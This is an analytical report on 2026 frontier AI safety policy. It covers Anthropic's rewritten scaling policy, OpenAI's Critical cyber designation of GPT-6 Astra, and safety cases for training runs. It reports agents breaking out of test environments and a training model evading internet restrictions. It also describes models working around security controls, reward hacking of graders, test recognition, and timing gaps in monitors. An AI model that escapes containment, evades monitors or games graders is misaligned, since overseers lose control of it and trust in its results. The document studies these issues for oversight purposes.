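| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a model has enough access and skill that serious sabotage is plausible | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how staff monitor them | A strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
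| Automated research: models replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers | Complete a set of security, monitoring and testing projects, and publish the results | A strong argument covering attacks by states, misuse by insiders up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors were careless, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Without explanation, Anthropic has also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing as a possible addition.

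Two promises to delay remain. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

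In version 3.1 of its policy (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it may pause in other circumstances too, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It did delay a training run in November 2026, nine months after giving up the general promise.

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all public models together, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. It must explain how the models' abilities, possible attacks and safeguards fit together, how large the remaining risk is, and why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic continues despite a high risk across the industry, partly because others are already creating the same danger, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that reasoning is a major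 factor, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky defends requiring review only at this late stage, arguing that the practice is new and the stakes are high. A reviewer who had seen secret material could criticise the company in public, and the company could hardly respond without revealing that material. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. Anthropic started trial reviews before any rule required them, and since April the Trust has been able to request a review.

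Another change reduced scrutiny inside the company. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the full Risk Report and object if the public version omitted something important. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic gives its rapid growth as one reason, and a report that thousands of people can read is hard to keep confidential. But the staff who read the full text are the main check on whether the company has cut too much.

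### Automated AI research, before and after

The threshold for automated AI research shows most clearly what changed, because Anthropic's models were already approaching the old one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lower: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper: it can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
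| What Anthropic must do | Lower: ASL-3 security and a written case that it has dealt with the risk from misaligned models. Upper: ASL-4 safeguards, largely undefined | Complete its planned safety projects and report on them | The same |
| Strong argument for safety | Required | Recommended to the whole industry | Recommended to the whole industry |

In effect, Anthropic kept the upper threshold and removed the lower one, along with the duty to write a case for safety on reaching it. Two weeks earlier, when it published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had repeated that the lower threshold was becoming hard to rule out. The rewrite was not a reaction to that one result, because Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy for a year, though the timing looks bad. Risk Reports also continue the kind of analysis in the sabotage report.

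Anthropic has had to rewrite the remaining threshold twice. Version 3.0 did not make clear whether "two years of progress in one" referred to the abilities of AI models or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the abilities of models, which is the more demanding measure because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress. In its example, developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, which increases effective compute ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean making two years of gains in one, an 81-fold increase.

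In version 3.4, Anthropic addressed the case where AI tools make research dramatically faster but another obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, slows it by the same amount. The company would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress stays constant and it wants to catch the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing. This definition is consistent, but models might do most of the company's research, including much of the analysis of their own safety, without triggering the threshold until they could replace the entire research staff. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

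### The first eight months of the Roadmap

The safety projects that now replace ASL-4 are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but it reports on its own progress and tries not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic (2026) describes the roadmap as of 19 October, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the goals' original wording.

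| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security research | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Study how rules on keeping customer data affect safety | 1 April 2026 | Met, but Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Plan a small research environment under extreme security | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | Broadly met, according to Anthropic |
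| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
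| Keep central records of all critical AI development and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress, with data centres added |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest evidence behind it. Anthropic built an automated system and tested it against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions it had given to bounty hunters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounty programmes took weeks or months. In February the company had expressed only moderate confidence that it could do this, so the goal was ambitious as well as achievable. The result is less reassuring about the classifiers, because an attacker with a similarly capable system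 might also find weaknesses quickly.

The secure research environment went less smoothly. In May Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months to concentrate on ordinary security improvements. It was also sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built trial environments to measure how much productivity would suffer, though without the matching physical security. It now plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon. Some of what Anthropic had doubted in spring turned out to be feasible, though isolating finished models is presumably easier than isolating a whole research programme.

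The Constitution goal came closest to failure. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was a sensible reason to stop the checks, but Anthropic then retired the whole goal without replacing it, so the October Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment.

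A more serious problem is that Anthropic's models could cross the automated research threshold before its security is ready. Anthropic thinks this could plausibly happen as early as the beginning of 2027, but its target date for broad security improvements is July 2027. The old policy would have required a pause if a model crossed the upper threshold before the security was ready. Under the new one, Anthropic would report the gap and could carry on unless it had a clear lead or all its competitors had strong safeguards.

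### What the critics say

The first complaint is that Anthropic has given up a powerful signal. Williams and Freund argue that the old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have shown other developers and governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release will not have the same effect. Karnofsky answers that nobody would believe an alarm based on ambiguous tests. This is persuasive when a company first becomes worried, but less so later, when the evidence may be clearer. He agrees that a lone pause could one day be right, but does not think he could write down the conditions in advance. If he is right, a government writing a law would have as much difficulty choosing the trigger for a pause as a company would.

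The loss of trust is harder to repair. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it promised to pause, and at $965 billion in a 2026 funding round. The essay treats the rewrite as a predictable result of the promise becoming expensive to keep. Karnofsky replies that changing the policy took a laborious year, and that people should judge a revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. But people outside the company value a commitment because it is supposed to hold even when the company's view of the merits changes. Anthropic's board can revise the policy, so the promise was only as strong as the board's willingness to keep it. No contract, regulator or law was in place to strengthen it.

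Critics also fear that competitors will copy the weaker promises and ignore the new reports. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they can now cite its judgement that the old commitments were unrealistic. Karnofsky doubts that much would be lost, because he does not believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long. He hopes that outsiders will compare the companies' reports and goals and put pressure on the worst companies. This could work only if other developers publish documents detailed enough to compare.

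The sharpest criticism concerns self-assessment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He sympathises with a company that doesn't know where all its red lines will be, but thinks it is a bad sign that Anthropic cannot name any. In his reading, Anthropic could keep every current commitment and still have almost no meaningful limit on which models it releases. He considers the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the need for approval from senior executives and the board the most important parts of the policy. All three depend on people at Anthropic or on bodies close to it. The old policy had the same weakness, since Anthropic judged its own thresholds, but it at least stated what would follow from an unfavourable judgement.

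Williams and Freund also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, if only collective action can keep the risk low, the company should be campaigning much harder for regulation. Anthropic has since added two policy goals to the Roadmap. The first is a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, due on 15 December 2026. The second is a set of options for governments to limit the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027, though Anthropic may instead publish an explanation of why it decided against a proposal.

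Their overall verdict is mixed. They were rather negative at first, mainly because of the pause, but became more positive as they studied the details. Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard, and they knew of no other frontier company that explained in a structured way why it was going ahead with its models, including internal ones. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

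That preference makes sense only if Anthropic would have broken the promise, which nobody can now check. The company kept its promise on ASL-3, where it had described the safeguards in advance and could afford them. In the promise it abandoned, it had neither defined the safeguards nor limited their cost. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would avoid both faults. Version 3.4 lacks two of the commitments they suggest, a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals and a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

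## OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic rewrote its policy before declaring that any model needed ASL-4. OpenAI had also not written the safeguards for its own top level. In August 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra, which it was preparing to release, might already have reached that level. OpenAI was concerned that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without human help.

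### The framework of 2023

OpenAI published its first safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. The framework rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would score each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

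These limits applied to forecasts as well as test results. Stronger security takes time to build, so OpenAI planned to predict dangerous abilities and to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In one of its worked examples, staff discover a better way to prompt models and predict that cyber risk will become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The company then stops training that model until safeguards can reduce the risk to high.

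OpenAI's threshold classified a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model could find unknown flaws and write working attacks "across all software projects" without human help, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. A model could be extremely dangerous without meeting the first condition, because that condition covered all software projects.

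### High and Critical since 2025

When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it believed that none of its models could cause severe harm through biology or cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The revised framework therefore focuses on safeguards for "future models more capable than those we have today". It drops the low and medium levels, which had played no part in decisions. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is now High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one.

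The policy now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) highlighted the removal of mass manipulation from the list. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and was better handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

For cyber capability, the two levels work as follows.

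| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and writes working attacks without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Required during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, then enough safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whether or not it plans a release |
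| Required before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no separate list |

Cyber is the only one of the three High levels that requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI reasoned that a model skilled enough to defeat security could escape its isolated test environment or evade monitoring, and that the company would then be unable to track any other danger.

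OpenAI gives examples of safeguards for High models and ways to test them. The safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, checking users' identities, restricting internet access and having a second model watch an agent's actions. OpenAI gives no such examples for Critical models. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

### Designating models early

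OpenAI had regularly applied High safeguards before it had proof that a model needed them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, confirms that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

Biology was the first area in which OpenAI treated a model as High. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching that level and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

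OpenAI did the same for cyber capability. In *OpenAI*, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could be High. It was also setting up an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber.

Mistakenly classifying a model as High causes fairly little disruption, as would Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 if it proved unnecessary. At Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development, so the same caution could be far more disruptive.

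### From doubt to designation

OpenAI was already improving its security when the question about Astra arose. During a test in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. At a security conference in early August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

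Within days, new tests of Astra and the opinions of experts led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements for isolated environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

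Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between jobs. It describes the delays to research as a great cost but does not quantify them.

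On 1 September OpenAI made a firm designation after earlier doubt. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and generated far less text. During the test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws.

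The most important evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so this result is much stronger evidence of capability than a high benchmark score. It also matches the wording of the threshold more closely.

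The published evidence does not quite match the definition. OpenAI said Astra met the first condition, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how much the experts helped. Under the 2023 wording, the same results would have looked more like High than Critical, because High already included attacks on well-protected targets without human help.

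OpenAI may have had further results that it did not publish, and its framework allows it to judge all the evidence together. OpenAI was cautious in this case. But two people reading the same published results could reasonably disagree about Astra's level, and a developer under more pressure could use that uncertainty to avoid a designation.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a model that refused such work. OpenAI accepted that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, even some with no obvious connection to security.

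Before the release, OpenAI tested Astra for two risks. The first was that someone would trick it into helping with a cyberattack. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other defences, such as classifiers and stricter rules for suspicious accounts, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

The second danger was that Astra would attack something unprompted. Staff gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model that recognised the test would produce the same result. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and can stop a task, which would help if it behaved differently in real use.

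OpenAI had less than four weeks to prepare safeguards for a new level of danger. It could move quickly because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, and the July incident had already forced it to rebuild its research systems. Treating earlier models as High therefore helped, even if some of them didn't strictly need it. It is harder to establish whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI has never published a figure for how low a "sufficiently minimized" risk must be.

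### Whether the framework told OpenAI what to do

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached the Critical threshold until the company had specified suitable safeguards. The framework identified the kinds of danger those safeguards would have to address, but it contained no standard for deciding when they were strong enough.

In August, OpenAI halted only work that did not meet its new security requirements. This is defensible because the company had not yet designated Astra as Critical and could argue that the new requirements were the missing standard. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until a full Critical standard existed, and OpenAI published nothing resembling one until 1 September, when it explained what its safeguards had to prevent. The framework does not settle which reading is correct because it does not specify how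 detailed the standard must be or who must approve it.

Critics had noticed the gap more than a year earlier. A commentary on the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It expressed particular concern about the cyber thresholds and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI had a reason to wait before writing detailed rules for Critical models. In April 2025 it had no model close to that level, and the rules might have been wrong. Some of the measures it applied to Astra came from lessons it learned only in July 2026. But by February 2026 it was treating a model as High, which gave it six months to write the Critical standard. Anthropic's original policy had required the company to define its tests one level ahead. Without such a rule, OpenAI had to decide what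 Critical safeguards meant while it had a finished or nearly finished model waiting for release, a conflict of interest that rules written in advance are supposed to prevent.

The forecast also didn't give OpenAI the warning it had hoped for in 2023, when it imagined staff having six months' notice of a critical model. OpenAI said publicly that Astra might be critical only after several days of tests on the model, which already existed.

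### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August, while the designation was still uncertain, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The current framework is mostly organised around decisions to release a model, but the July incident happened during internal testing. OpenAI said it would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release.

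Press coverage, including Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), described this as a rewrite. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further, reporting that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated. OpenAI's own wording was milder, but it had conceded that the framework did not cover enough.

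OpenAI has since published parts of the new approach. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines and said that a framework to formalise them was in progress. On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. According to IT之家's summary of that post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI believes that requiring stronger evidence during training slows releases but increases confidence in their safety.

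As of early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework itself, so the 2025 version still applied, including its blank entries for Critical models in biology and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The blank entry for self-improvement is especially worrying because Pachocki thinks AI could begin to sharply speed up pretraining research as soon as 2027.

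Who now does this work inside the company is also disputed. In 2023 OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for tests, forecasts and monthly reports. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Management appoints the group's members and can make decisions without them, but the board can reverse those decisions.

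Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the project, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised outside evaluation only when it thought a release warranted it and a suitable evaluator was available.

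### The clause about less careful rivals

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards in that field only if three conditions hold:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
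- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that its own restrictions prevent less harm if a rival carelessly releases a model that gives anyone the same dangerous help. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report on the revision, linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly and noted that critics had already accused the company of lowering its standards. OpenAI's answer is the set of conditions it placed on the clause, and it included the last one expressly to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

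The conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's former exception, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But they set a weak minimum, since safeguards slightly better than a reckless competitor's could still be poor. OpenAI's argument also works better for misuse than for misalignment. A rival's unguarded model may give attackers another source of help, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of a test.

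OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September did not invoke the clause, but competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even when the clause is not used. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the risk already created by other companies' models, and the safeguards on those models, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If a rival is careless, the group could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, and OpenAI would have no duty to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

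## OpenAI's conditions for continuing a frontier training run

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework mainly to decide whether it could release a finished model. In 2026, after two incidents in its own research systems, OpenAI began requiring evidence of safety before a large training run could start or continue.

### Why training needs its own safety test

During reinforcement learning (RL), a model often writes and runs code or uses other software, so it can cause harm before anyone has evaluated the finished version. Training also changes the model's behaviour, so test results from the start of a run may no longer hold a week later.

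In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, a research model in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot.

Based on tests it ran after the July incident, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, but it had not applied them to the agents being tested. In research, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do.

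### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, and some of the pauses overlapped.

| Work that stopped | Dates | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | From just after the July incident | OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed jobs one by one |
| RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | After OpenAI had strengthened and attacked its research environments and extended its monitoring |
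| The largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | Under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | From the 20 September incident to 1 October | Without live internet access |

The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives the start and end dates of the last pause, and IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

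The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Whether or not that run was involved, the requirements introduced over the summer had left a gap. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July the company cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. When OpenAI had its own agents attack the services that were still connected, they found weaknesses in almost every one.

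OpenAI now trains frontier models entirely offline, using stored copies of web pages. This fits Collingridge's advice to make a technology less sensitive to error, because it doesn't depend on predicting how the model will behave. OpenAI says it will keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it did not explain what those improvements would be.

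### Evidence from smaller runs

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained smaller models and tested them to see how they behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Researchers also use small models to forecast a large model's loss, which follows a well-tested curve, but they have no equally reliable curve for misbehaviour.

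Small runs are most useful for finding faults that the large run would share. Suppose the software that grades a model's work gives full marks to a program that fakes its test results. A fairly weak model may discover this, and staff can then correct the grader before the larger run. A small run can also reveal that a monitor loses records or that a shutdown command doesn't work, since neither fault depends much on the model's skill.

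Tests on small models are much less informative about behaviour that requires more ability. A small model may stay inside its test environment only because it cannot get out. OpenAI had the same difficulty forecasting GPT-4's programming ability, because it could not extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. A larger model may also be better at recognising a test or hiding its intentions.

Short tests in a small run would probably miss failures that develop over long tasks. In July, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that sometimes worked around security controls during internal use. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something staff would not have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions.

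Even if the larger model behaves exactly like the smaller one, it may make far more attempts at tasks. Suppose a small run includes 10,000 attempts and the model never tries to escape. If the probability that it tries to escape on any given attempt is p, the chance of seeing no tries is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. So the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would try to escape about 3,000 times in a run with 10 million attempts.

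Developers can narrow the gap by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the large run. OpenAI recommends having checkpoints attack the test environments and the systems around them, so that staff can find weaknesses before training continues. This still relies on Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, because the model must not change too much between checkpoints. Testing a checkpoint also means running a model that may be dangerous, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first.

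### What a safety case is

OpenAI wants to combine such evidence in a safety case for each run. A safety case has a claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. The argument is necessary because a test result rarely proves safety by itself. For example, if a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, someone still has to explain why the remaining 1 percent is tolerable.

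*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation and other industries also adopted them. Safety cases suit complicated systems because a regulator can set a goal and leave the operator to show how its design meets that goal.

Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), which sorts the arguments into four kinds:

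- inability, meaning that the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe;
- control, meaning that outside measures would stop it;
- trustworthiness, meaning that it would behave well even if it could do harm;
- deference, meaning that people can rely on the judgement of other, credible AI systems that it is safe.

Inability is the simplest argument, but it stops working as models improve. Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical in cyber, it could hardly argue that later versions would be unable to attack the systems around them, so it had to rely mainly on arguments about control and trustworthiness.

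Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deciding whether to deploy a model, though they thought their method could be adapted to training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Two years later, OpenAI took up the question of how to justify training.

### The guidelines of September 2026

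On 29 September, while its training was paused, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists three headings: technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

The technical safeguards cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Staff should check training tasks and adjust graders so that the model earns no reward for cheating. They should also track whether it recognises when it is being tested, and define which results would block the run. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans. OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

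Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review a run's safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the safety case and any incidents should count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. The guidelines also call for "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how.

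If an incident occurs, OpenAI wants staff to look for its cause, respond according to its severity and disclose it afterwards. Developers should also be able to trace what else a misaligned model has affected, because it may have spread its faults, for example by generating training data or grading another model's work.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A more capable model may fail in ways its predecessor could not, so developers cannot just update the test scores in the previous safety case.

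In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give the board and technical staff a veto as well. He would count any attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. This would make the records more useful, since blocked attempts show what a model might do if the safeguard failed.

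By November, OpenAI had made part of this a rule. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which AI agents generate output must now have a link to an approved safety case.

### A claim about a planned run

Suppose staff plan a larger RL run and claim they will stop the model before it does serious harm if it tries to reach the internet. They argue that a monitor will detect the attempt, a person will receive an alert, and the run will stop. As evidence, they report that in a smaller run the monitor caught 990 of 1,000 staged attempts and staff answered every alert promptly.

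This evidence supports the first two steps but not the third, because nobody tested whether the run would stop. A similar gap appeared in September, when the monitor detected what the model was doing and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

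OpenAI responded with Control Room, a central system that can block a job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This closes most of the gap in the third step, but the 35 seconds do not include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its systems picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. Under those targets, a fast-moving model could have close to an hour to act before the pause.

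The 990 detections are also less convincing if people or weaker models designed the staged attempts, because a more capable model may find a route that the monitor doesn't recognise. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, is examining a related problem. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can make them do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The answers depend on one another, since a record with no attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught them.

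Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### How established practice differs

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, criticized frontier safety cases in March 2026, six months before OpenAI published its guidelines. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Developers typically start a frontier safety case after they have built the model, they say, and treat the model as safe because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions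 throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the case for its safety.

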